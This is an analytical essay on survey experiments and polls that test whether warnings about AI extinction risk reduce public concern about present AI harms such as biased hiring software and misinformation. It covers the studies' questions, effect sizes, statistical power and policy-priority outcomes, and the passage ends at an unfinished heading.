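This question is flawed because "will cause" and "be capable of causing" are different things. A person might be certain that AI could help someone build a terrible weapon and equally certain that it never will. Hoes and Gilardi saw another flaw, that the answers might mix up how probable an outcome is with how bad it would be. Extinction headlines could make biased hiring seem more probable, because AI now looks more dangerous, but also more trivial, because it is not the end of the world. A single rating that blends the two judgements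 could then stay the same even though both had changed. Jecker and her co-authors' worry, that bias looks small beside a robot apocalypse, is about how bad the outcome seems.

In Study 2 they therefore asked two separate questions on scales from 1 to 10. Participants rated how likely they thought it was that each outcome "will occur within the next ten years", and answered "How significant would be the impact of each outcome, if it were to occur?" Study 3 included all three questions, to repeat the earlier tests and to see how far people distinguished between the measures. It used both the old and the new scale for capability so that the answers could be compared with those from Study 1.

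Other researchers separate likelihood from impact too. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) reports a survey in which 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters rated 18 scenarios on both. But it does not distinguish between short-term and long-term risks, a distinction Hoes and Gilardi's test depends on.

None of the three questions measures how worried people are. Yet a picture caption in the University of Zurich's press release said that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival, and Hoes wrote on X that people consistently prioritise current threats over "sci-fi doom". Mowshowitz objects that lower ratings of likelihood show only that people think extinction is less likely, which is unsurprising because the present harms are already happening. The ten-year limit makes the ratings an even poorer measure of worry, because someone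 who expects disaster in 2050 should give it a low rating.

On the impact question, participants in Study 3 rated existential risks about the same as immediate risks and benefits. People picturing the death of everyone would presumably have rated existential risks higher, which suggests that many took "significant" to mean something vaguer.

These are good reasons to distrust comparisons between extinction and bias, but they matter much less for comparisons between groups. Even if a badly worded question raises everyone's rating of biased software, a fall in concern would still show up as a lower average in the group that read about extinction, unless the wording made the question useless as a measure of concern.

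### Questions that prompt their own answers

Asking people about a present harm reminds them of it, so the experiments can detect whether people come to see the harm as less serious, but not whether they pay less attention to it. The pandemic reduced attention most. An open question such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?" would come closer to measuring attention. In Studies 1 and 2, Hoes and Gilardi had participants rank the risks against one another, but still gave them the list.

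The questionnaire also exposed the control group to a little of the treatment. In Study 3 everybody rated all the statements in random order, so people who had seen no headlines still read about existential risks, many of them before they had finished rating the immediate risks. This slightly narrows the difference between the groups. But researchers learn more about a person's view of present harms from ratings of several statements than from a rating of one, which might be about a harm she has never thought about.

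Researchers could instead question people both before and after they read the headlines, and compare each person's answers. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* describes how popular this design has become since Clifford, Sheagley and Piston recommended it in 2021, when they largely dismissed the fear that earlier questions would distort later answers. It cautions that the 2021 evidence comes from six experiments on convenience samples of fairly professional respondents. The design may also be less suitable for testing the distraction hypothesis. If participants rated biased software just before reading about extinction, present harms would be fresh in their minds, and they might repeat their earlier rating to be consistent. Both effects would make distraction harder to detect.

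### What counts as a test of distraction

Sorting the statements into existential and immediate risks assumes that people see a difference between them. Hoes and Gilardi checked this with a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of answers that go up and down together. They found that the existential and immediate statements belonged to different factors, so a single factor, such as a general suspicion of AI that raised people's ratings of every danger, was not enough to explain the answers.

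So a person's view of one kind of risk differs at least partly from her view of the other, and it makes sense to ask whether headlines can move the two separately. The result does not favour either the finite pool of worry or spillover, because two distinct concerns can compete for the same capacity or rise together.

Before collecting data for each study, Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, 69 in all. Preregistration stops researchers from searching their results for a pattern and then presenting it as what they had predicted. It was especially useful here because they measured 19 outcomes over the three studies, including support for AI regulation, willingness to sign a petition, and belief in conspiracies and in falsehoods unrelated to AI. One outcome, the importance of other societal issues, bears on whether worry about AI crowds out worry about everything else, but they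 report no results for it in the main text of their article.

Testing this many hypotheses makes false positives more likely. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its P value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. With 69 tests and no real effects, about three would pass by chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore also report adjusted P values, which are higher to allow for the number of tests. The adjustment reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to confirm. A critic who suspects that catastrophe warnings distract from present harms can fairly object that it makes a small fall in concern easier to dismiss.

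Hoes and Gilardi changed their questions and plans from study to study, and documented the changes in each new preregistration. They put their data and code in a public archive. Study 3 is the most informative of the three for the distraction hypothesis because it has the most participants, drops the side questions and measures present harms with all three ratings.

None of the plans could turn a failure to find distraction into proof that there is none. Woodley and colleagues faced the same problem with demand effects and estimated how large an effect their data still allowed. Hoes and Gilardi set no such limit on distraction in their article, so readers have to judge from the size and uncertainty of each estimate how far concern about present harms could have fallen without the experiments detecting it.

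## What happened to concern about present harms

Participants who had read about extinction mostly rated present harms about the same as participants who had read nothing, or slightly higher. The exception was Study 2, where they thought present harms would have a smaller impact.

In Study 3, Hoes and Gilardi found that participants already thought AI significantly more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms significantly more likely within ten years. Participants also rated AI's benefits above existential risks on both questions, but they rated the impact of all three about the same. Reading five headlines about extinction did not change this order.

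In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme, and jobs and children were the strongest. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how extinction stories relate to their own lives. If so, these stories might make too little impression to distract anyone from present harms.

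Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did affect readers, though. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with people who read none, so a plus sign means that the headlines raised the rating. The article prints P values below 0.005 as 0.00. The intervals in the last column were calculated from the article's estimates and P values and do not appear in the article itself. "At widest" marks the rows where the exact P value is unknown.

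| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P | 95% interval (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 | +0.08 to +0.48 at widest |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 | +0.08 to +0.42 at widest |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 | +0.01 to +0.61 |
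| Capability, present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 | +0.05 to +0.31 at widest |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 | +0.02 to +0.22 |
| Capability, present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.11 to +0.39 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 | +0.03 to +0.69 |
| Likelihood, present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.18 to +0.32 |
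| Impact, present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 | −0.71 to −0.13 at widest |
| Impact, present harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 | −0.18 to +0.40 |

The most reliable result is the rise in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, which appeared in both studies that measured it and survived the adjustment on the five-point scale both times. The effect is modest. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point while the rest stay put. The ten-point scale has more than twice the range, so the rise should have been about 0.56 if people had scaled their answers in proportion. It was 0.31, and it did not survive the adjustment. Even this effect therefore depends a good deal on how the researchers asked the question.

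### What a non-significant result can rule out

Most of the effects on present harms are not statistically significant after the adjustment. Chance could fairly easily have produced differences of that size if the headlines had no effect, but the headlines may still have had one. An experiment with twenty participants, for example, would hardly ever find a significant effect even if headlines did influence readers.

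A study rules out true effects that would not fit its data reasonably well. The range of effects that would fit depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary across repeats of the study with new participants.

In Study 3, the headlines' estimated effect on the perceived impact of present harms was +0.11 points (P = 0.45). This P value puts the estimate about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.15 and the 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to +0.40.

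On its own, Study 3 makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely, but its data fit either a fall of 0.1 or a rise of 0.3. The limits for the other ratings in Study 3 are similar or tighter. The data fit a fall of up to 0.18 in the perceived likelihood of present harms and up to 0.11 in AI's perceived capability to cause them. On the five-point capability scale, the interval lies entirely above zero.

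Whether a fall of 0.2 would matter depends on how distraction is supposed to work. The rating for extinction rose by 0.31 on the ten-point capability scale. If present AI harms lose everything that extinction gains, their ratings should have fallen by about 0.31, and Study 3 makes a fall that large unlikely on all three ratings. But if present AI harms are only one of ten worries that share the loss, along with things like rent and a parent's health, each would fall by about 0.03, which is too little to detect with 4,800 participants. (This treats ratings of capability as a measure of worry, which they are only roughly.) The experiments are therefore a much better test of whether extinction draws concern from present AI harms specifically than of whether it draws concern from everything.

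### The fall in Study 2

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than people who had read nothing. This is the largest effect on any rating of present harms in the ten-point results, and it is in the direction the critics predicted. The impact question is also the closest to the prediction by Jecker and her co-authors that bias seems trivial beside a robot apocalypse.

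The adjusted P value, 0.051, is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but that is a poor reason to set the result aside, because a P value of 0.049 would be only slightly stronger evidence. A better reason is that Study 3 repeated the question three weeks later and found no fall. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results on impact as mixed and do not try to explain the difference.

The two results are hard to reconcile if the true effect was the same in both studies. The standard error was at most about 0.15 in Study 2 and about 0.15 in Study 3, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.21. The results are 0.53 points apart, or about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one in a hundred pairs of studies. But three of the ratings of present harms appear in two studies, and a large gap in any of them would have drawn the same attention,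 so about three in a hundred is a fairer estimate.

Study 3's estimate on this question was no more precise than Study 2's, even though it had 4,800 participants and Study 2 had 3,000. If four groups of 1,200 people had all rated the impact of present harms, a standard error of 0.15 would require their answers to have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The maximum on a ten-point scale is 4.5, when half the participants choose 1 and the other half choose 10, and ratings averaged over several statements shouldn't vary nearly as much as 3.6. Each participant may have answered on only some of the scales, so that each comparison involved far fewer people than the total suggests.

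Study 3 is still strong evidence against a fall as large as 0.42, because it would have detected one about four times in five. It is weaker evidence against a smaller fall. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by precision, gives a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from −0.35 to +0.06. This is a crude summary of two results that disagree, but it shows that the combined evidence on impact leans slightly towards distraction.

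Nationality is unlikely to fully explain why concern about present harms fell in Study 2 but not in Study 3. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American, so the warnings may have distracted only the British. But if the Americans in Study 2 had reacted like those in Study 3, whose ratings rose by 0.11, the British ratings would have had to fall by 0.95 to produce the average change of −0.42. No other effect in the three studies is even half that size. Anyone could settle this by analysing the two countries separately in the archived data.

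A more interesting explanation is contrast. After reading five headlines about the end of humanity, people may have a higher standard for calling the impact of misinformation "significant". In Study 2, the control group saw at most one statement about extinction. In Study 3, the control group rated several, which may have given them the same standard and so removed the difference between the groups.

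If that is right, the critics may still be wrong about what happened in readers' minds. Suppose the woman who rated biased hiring software at 8 lowers it to 7 after reading a warning about extinction. She may think the software is as harmful as before but want to keep 9 and 10 for human extinction. Or the warning may have made the harm seem smaller to her, as Jecker and her co-authors fear. Because the rating is 7 either way, asking how much money she would spend on fixing the software, or how many hours she would give to a campaign about it, would help show which happened.

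In Study 2, the extinction headlines also raised the perceived likelihood of present harms by 0.36, which further complicates the critics' case. That result is weaker, though, and did not survive the adjustment either. If both effects are real, readers came to think present harms more probable but less serious. Someone who rated both likelihood and impact at 7 would move to 7.36 and 6.58. Multiplying the two ratings gives a rough measure of expected harm, which would barely change, from 49 to 48.4. Study 1 asked only a single capability question, so it would have missed such a pattern.

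### How far the numbers support the paper's title

The article's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms. The estimates for capability and likelihood support this fairly well, since all five are positive and their intervals leave little room for a fall. The evidence on impact is weaker, because one study found a fall and the other was too imprecise to rule out a small one.

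The article's results section is more careful than its title. In that section, Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they "do not find consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Both statements are accurate, because an effect can be absent on average and still occur in some people or in response to some messages. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, treat the finding as evidence against a simple form of the distraction hypothesis in individuals.

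Some readers have drawn the stronger conclusion that extinction warnings increase concern about present harms (the spillover pattern). Six of the seven estimates for present harms are positive, which gives this some support. On the five-point scale, AI's perceived capability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 in Study 1 and 0.12 in Study 3, roughly two-thirds and one-half of the rise for existential harms in the same studies.

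Only Study 1's result remained significant after the adjustment, and Study 1 used only the ambiguous capability question. Readers can think AI is more capable of taking people's jobs without being more troubled by job losses. The likelihood question measures concern better, but its rise of 0.36 in Study 2 shrank to 0.07 in Study 3. Anyone who dismisses the fall of 0.42 because its adjusted P value is 0.051 also has to dismiss the likelihood question's rises, whose adjusted P values are much higher.

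A rise in concern about present harms could also come from reading any news about AI. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about AI's benefits would help to rule this out, but the article gives no estimate for that comparison.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. Study 3 is a replication, but the same researchers ran it with much the same materials. A new study would be most useful if it focused on the perceived impact of present harms, varied whether participants rate one statement or many, and recruited enough people to detect a fall of 0.2 points. To detect an effect that small, researchers usually want a standard error of about 0.07. That is half of Study 3's and would require four times as many people in each comparison.

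### Whether present harms distract from catastrophe

People who work on extinction risk sometimes make the opposite complaint, that talk about bias and misinformation draws attention away from a danger that could kill everyone.

Headlines about present harms could lower concern about extinction, even though extinction headlines do not lower concern about present harms. Extinction headlines make AI look powerful, but headlines about present harms often make it look unreliable. Someone who reads that a hiring program rejects good candidates, or that a chatbot makes up court cases, might reasonably conclude that software this poor is not about to overpower humanity. Headlines about convincing deepfakes would not make AI look unreliable, so the result would probably depend on which harms the headlines described.

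Hoes and Gilardi also had the group that read about present harms rate existential risks, but they report no estimate of how the headlines changed those ratings. Their preregistered distraction hypothesis concerns the opposite effect, that headlines about existential risks reduce concern about present harms. The archived data would allow the missing comparison without new participants.

The comparison would have limited power. With a standard error of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more, and most effects in these experiments were smaller. If the headlines about present harms lowered concern about extinction by 0.2 points, the comparison would probably not detect it.

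### Longer warnings and expert readers

A whole argument might affect people differently from five headlines, but the studies that have tried one concentrate on extinction and neglect present harms.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports one of these experiments, in which the participants were AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, read one of four passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, wrote one, and the technologist Bill Joy, who was mainly concerned with other technologies, wrote another. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth passage, included for comparison,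 was a Wired magazine article on preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention extinction.

After the warnings, experts agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. The changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Field thinks this may show that experts hold coherent worldviews that a short text cannot easily shift.

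That may be true, but the experiment was too small to have much chance of showing otherwise. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19 points, so the 95% interval for a difference between two groups of that size extends about 0.7 points either way. Asking people both before and after the reading narrows the interval somewhat, but the experiment could still easily miss an effect like the 0.28 that Hoes and Gilardi found in Study 1.

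None of the nine statements concerns present harms, so the ratings cannot show whether warnings of catastrophe distract from them. Two experts' written comments show the attitude behind the hypothesis. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one replied that the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another thought the misconception was that catastrophe would come from a rogue machine, when it might come from slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality. On that view, present harms could lead to catastrophe, so it makes little sense to ask whether one distracts from the other.

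The Harvard book event of March 2026 exposed people to much more warning about AI catastrophe than either experiment did. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, it consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the book and the paper, about 35 minutes of conversation in which the host raised counterarguments, and 13 minutes of audience questions. Surveys before and after the event asked how likely AI is to cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

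The effect depended strongly on how much people already knew. Of the 15 people who had heard or read a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, the effect is most likely among those new to the idea of AI causing extinction, since the warnings change their views of extinction the most. A survey-wide average could hide a loss of concern in this group. Hoes and Gilardi could check for this only if they had measured how familiar participants were with the idea before showing them the headlines.

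The Harvard survey's closest test of distraction was a question about whether people agreed with the May 2023 extinction statement, which calls for making reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks". Strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. But people could agree without saying what should get less attention, and Richards and colleagues think such a trade-off is unavoidable.

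### Surveys that correlate the two worries

Surveys that measure both worries in the same people have found that those who worry more about AI catastrophe also tend to worry more about present harms. In October 2025 Travis M. asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 aspects of AI, including superintelligence, bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and reported the results in *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking. These questions measured worry more directly than any in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. Misinformation worried people most, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence ranked lower, but people were still more than "somewhat concerned" about it on average.

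Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, in which one dominant factor explained about half of the variation in people's answers. This need not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose factor analysis separated existential from immediate risks, because a general level of concern about AI can coexist with narrower concerns. The list of 16 also contains only a few items about distant dangers, perhaps too few for a separate factor to show up clearly.

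An earlier German survey found a similar pattern. The polling firm Forsa interviewed 1,506 people aged 14 and over by telephone for the federal government's press office in late June 2023, four weeks after the extinction statement. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed the answers with a Bayesian network, a statistical model that maps which answers depend on which others. People who feared that AI would become uncontrollable were also more likely to expect it to spread misinformation. This pattern would be unexpected if the warnings that spring had made people choose between the two concerns.

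Still, such correlations cannot show whether warnings distract people, because they compare different people at one moment, and distraction is a change within a person. Some people worry about most things, and some choose high numbers in surveys whatever the question. Either tendency can create a positive correlation even if warnings do distract.

Suppose the woman who rates her worry about biased software at 8 and extinction at 4 has a calmer colleague who rates them at 3 and 1. After reading a warning, each worries two points more about extinction and one point less about the software. The woman now rates the software at 7 and extinction at 6, and her colleague rates them at 2 and 3. The warning has distracted both of them from the software, but the woman still worries more than her colleague about both risks.

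A negative correlation would be equally weak evidence of distraction. Field found that AI experts fall into two camps, one that sees future AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Experts in the second camp were more likely to work on safety and focused more on future risks than current ones. Warnings need not have caused this focus. A safety researcher may have chosen her job because catastrophe already interested her more than present harms such as biased hiring software.

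## What happened to policy priorities and support for regulation

People can stay as worried about present harms and still want their government to deal with something else first. For example, a woman might rate her worry about biased hiring software at 8 both before and after reading an extinction warning, then write to her representative about extinction instead of audits of hiring software.

Ratings can miss changes in priorities because people who rate items one by one often give top marks to so many that researchers can't tell which matter most, a problem that Trippenbach and colleagues call "top-box inflation". A ranking forces people to choose but doesn't show how far apart the items are. Having people divide a budget among the items shows both the order and the gaps.

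Suppose a researcher asks the woman to divide $100 between audits of hiring software, research on preventing extinction, and road repairs. She gives the audits $40, the research $10 and the roads $50. After reading an extinction warning, she moves $20 from the roads to the research, so her priorities have changed but the audits still get $40.

If the researcher had left roads off the list, the extra money for extinction could only have come from the audits. On a list with only AI risks, any gain for extinction therefore has to appear as a loss for present harms. To show that extinction warnings draw support away from present AI harms in particular, critics need evidence from lists that include other things to cut.

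Many political choices don't require giving up one policy for another. A voter can sign two petitions, and a legislature can pass one bill on hiring software and another on the most powerful AI systems. The limit on lawmaking that Richards and his co-authors point to applies to legislators, not to survey respondents.

### Concern and salience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argued in October 2026 that concern about AI has diverged from its salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind as important without prompting. Many people express concern when a pollster asks about AI, but few rank it high among the issues facing the country. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of people name AI, or the advance of computers and technology, as the most important issue. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of those people are thinking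 of something fairly mundane, such as the construction of a nearby data centre, though they give no data on this.

By contrast, when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, roughly a hundred times as many. The two figures don't conflict, since someone can think AI very risky and still think the cost of living a bigger problem.

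The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, found the same gap in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 57% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, but they ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

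So few people name present AI harms when asked about the most important issue that an extinction warning can hardly reduce the number. But such questions probably understate how much people care about these harms. A warehouse worker who fears that a robot will take her job would naturally answer "unemployment" or "the economy". Trippenbach and colleagues think much of the public sees AI this way, as one of a wider set of pressures that make life less secure.

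This makes changes in AI's salience hard to interpret. If the warehouse worker read several extinction warnings and changed her answer from "unemployment" to "AI", pollsters would record a rise in AI's salience, even though extinction had replaced a present harm of AI as her main concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues also use Google searches as a rough measure of public attention. Worldwide searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and barely rose around the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose a little then.

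A present harm seems to have prompted the searches about regulation, and interest in extinction rose at the same time. This is weak evidence, as Trippenbach and colleagues partly acknowledge, because search figures jump with the news and don't predict lasting political activity. Google also scales its charts to the most popular term, so a modest rise in searches about regulation after the extinction statement could have been too small to see beside the 2025 surge.

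### The outcomes missing from Hoes and Gilardi's article

Hoes and Gilardi's secondary questions bear directly on priorities. Study 1 used a ranking by impact, and Study 2 added a ranking by likelihood and a measure of support for AI governance and policies. They also recorded whether participants supported a petition for responsible AI development separately from whether they signed it.

The article's main text does not report whether the extinction headlines changed the rankings, increased support for regulation, or made people less willing to sign. It also gives no results for the importance of other societal issues. Hoes and Gilardi refer readers to an appendix for a fuller account of their analysis plans, and anyone could calculate the missing estimates from their archived data.

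Omitting the rankings limits how far the article's conclusions reach, though there is nothing sinister about leaving outcomes out of a short article. Hoes and Gilardi write that present harms remain people's "top priorities" after they read about extinction. But the article reports only ratings, which did not require anyone to say what should come first. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes refers more carefully to attention to present problems, which fits the ratings better.

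The rankings would be better, though imperfect, evidence of priorities. A participant could rank extinction first for impact because it would kill everyone, and still want the government to start with biased software because it knows how to fix that.

The petition is less informative about distraction because "responsible AI development" covers both preventing extinction and preventing discrimination, and a person could sign with either in mind. If the extinction headlines made people more willing to sign, that would show that the headlines could mobilise them, but not whether the new signatories cared about present harms. The measure of support for AI governance has the same weakness unless Hoes and Gilardi asked about particular policies, such as audits for bias, and analysed the answers one policy at a time.

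The experiments could easily have missed a small effect on petitions. If the 3,000 participants in Study 1 were split evenly into four groups, each had 750 people. If half the control group supported the petition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from another group would extend about five percentage points either way. Signing is probably much rarer than support, and groups of 750 couldn't reliably detect a drop in signing from 3% to 2%, even though a campaign would lose a third of its signatures.

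### Which message works best, and what it does to other causes

Campaigners want to know which message is most persuasive, while critics of extinction warnings want to know whether the warnings weaken support for action on present harms. People often cite experiments on the first question in arguments about the second, but the two questions need different comparisons. The table gives invented results for an experiment that would answer both.

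| What people read | Support for audits of hiring software | Support for limits on the most powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% |
| An extinction warning | 60% | 54% |
| A story about biased hiring software | 68% | 51% |

The story about hiring software has the larger effect, raising support for audits by eight points, while the extinction warning raises support for limits on powerful AI by four. But the extinction warning does not distract people from present harms, because support for audits is 60% with or without it. If support for audits were 55% among those who read the warning, the critics would be right, whatever the warning's effect on support for limits on powerful AI.

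The table also applies to an editor who has room for only one story. If she ran the extinction warning instead of the story about hiring software, support for audits would be 60% rather than 68%.

Hoes and Gilardi's Study 2 appears to be the only experiment that had one group read about extinction, another read about present harms, and both answer questions about regulation. Most other researchers have compared good news about AI with bad. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), for example, some participants read a "social progress" sentence about AI making people safer and improving lives, while others read a "Pandora's box" sentence that warned of disrupted lives and the possible end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second, and 58% among people who read neither. Because the "Pandora's box" sentence mentioned both present and existential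 dangers, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### The campaigners' message test

Trippenbach and colleagues' message test is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of warning as calls to action, and existential risk came last. In October 2025 they showed their American respondents 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

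Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, behind those about jobs and children. Respondents tended to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth out of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

These results count against one reason for expecting distraction, the fear of Jecker and her co-authors that extinction is so gripping that people ignore everything else. Given the choice, respondents generally found lost jobs and harm to children more compelling. But critics complain most often about the neglect of discrimination, and the closest theme, inequality, also scored poorly. Weapons of mass destruction scored well, which suggests that the weakness is specific to messages about extinction and does not extend to all messages about catastrophe.

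The method cannot show how much any message moved people. Every question produced one winner and one loser, so a theme could score well only if another scored badly. The scores could look the same whether all 18 messages made respondents more willing to act or none did, and there was no control group to tell these cases apart. Also, no respondents read about extinction and then said how much they supported a law on hiring software, so the test provides no evidence about the kind of distraction critics describe.

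Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do poorly. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the theme with the highest score, may therefore produce fewer letters to representatives than its score suggests.

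Campaigners from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations wrote the study, and they want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI. Their results support the strategy they recommend, which is a reason for caution. But they also say warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so the weak result for extinction messages went against their own experience. The main weakness is probably that the study tested only three messages per theme. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the results for the whole mental health theme, and one bad message on extinction could have done something similar.

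### What warnings about jobs do to support for regulation

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested messages about a single present harm, with a control group and a much larger sample. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read either nothing or one of three statements about automation and AI by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one called the future uncertain and mentioned both possibilities. Those who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly to continue the survey.

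In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or took away.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

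In this experiment, a bleak message about a present harm raised demand for government action but didn't make people more willing to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only around 3% did so on Change.org, and the researchers couldn't match those signatures to the statements people had read. So researchers can't rely on questions about support for regulation to find out whether extinction warnings weaken action on present harms.

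The falls in willingness to sign are modest and could well become non-significant after adjusting for the number of outcomes Battiston and colleagues tested. If the falls are real, a message can reduce political activity without making people complacent, because people who read the balanced statement were more likely to want politicians to intervene but less likely to say they would sign. Extinction warnings might have the same effect on campaigns about present harms by making the subject seem more complicated, but no statement in this experiment mentioned extinction.

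The results of this survey also depended on whether the question forced a choice. When participants could select any number of nine policies, support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one. They could choose only one petition, so gains for one meant losses for others. Among people willing to sign, the balanced statement raised the balanced petition's share by 6.1 points, although total willingness to sign fell.

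Reading almost anything about AI may make people slightly more supportive of regulating it. A rise in support for AI governance after Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines would therefore be little evidence that the warnings themselves caused it, unless it exceeded the rise after their headlines about AI's benefits.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference between the groups in support for intervention or for any particular policy. The smaller sample made a difference harder to detect, and Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened between the two surveys. Still, one short statement about AI apparently has little lasting effect on what people want from government, so a single extinction warning is unlikely to displace concern about present harms for long. Hearing such warnings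 for years could have a different effect.

### Making a distant danger feel close

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages are weak partly because runaway AI seems remote from people's own lives. If so, a warning that made extinction feel personal might move people much more, and might also compete more with present harms for their concern.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of making distant dangers feel personal, though neither of its experiments was about AI risk. Its system asks people about their circumstances, writes the opening of a story set in their own lives, and suggests ways to continue as they type. In one experiment, with 1,007 Americans, some participants used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist's appointment because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, some wrote about a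 cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. They were compared with people who read an expert's story on the same subject and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The personal stories made both issues feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 to 0.38 standard deviations, but their effect on policy support differed widely between the two experiments. Compared with the expert's story, they raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations and support for science funding by 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, they raised support for science funding by only 0.10, which was not significant.

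People may have firmer views about science funding than about satellites, and those who knew little about science funding changed their minds more. Between the experiments, the researchers also replaced two policy items with seven finer scales, so better measurement may explain part of the gap.

For extinction warnings, this means that even a big change in how near the danger feels may have little effect on what people want their government to do. Warnings are most likely to change policy views on subjects people know little about, and many people know little about AI extinction. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured support for the cause in the story, not what people would give up for it. An experiment on distraction would have to measure that too, for instance by asking people who had written about extinction to divide money between preventing it, auditing hiring software and repairing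 roads.

### Rules that cover both kinds of harm

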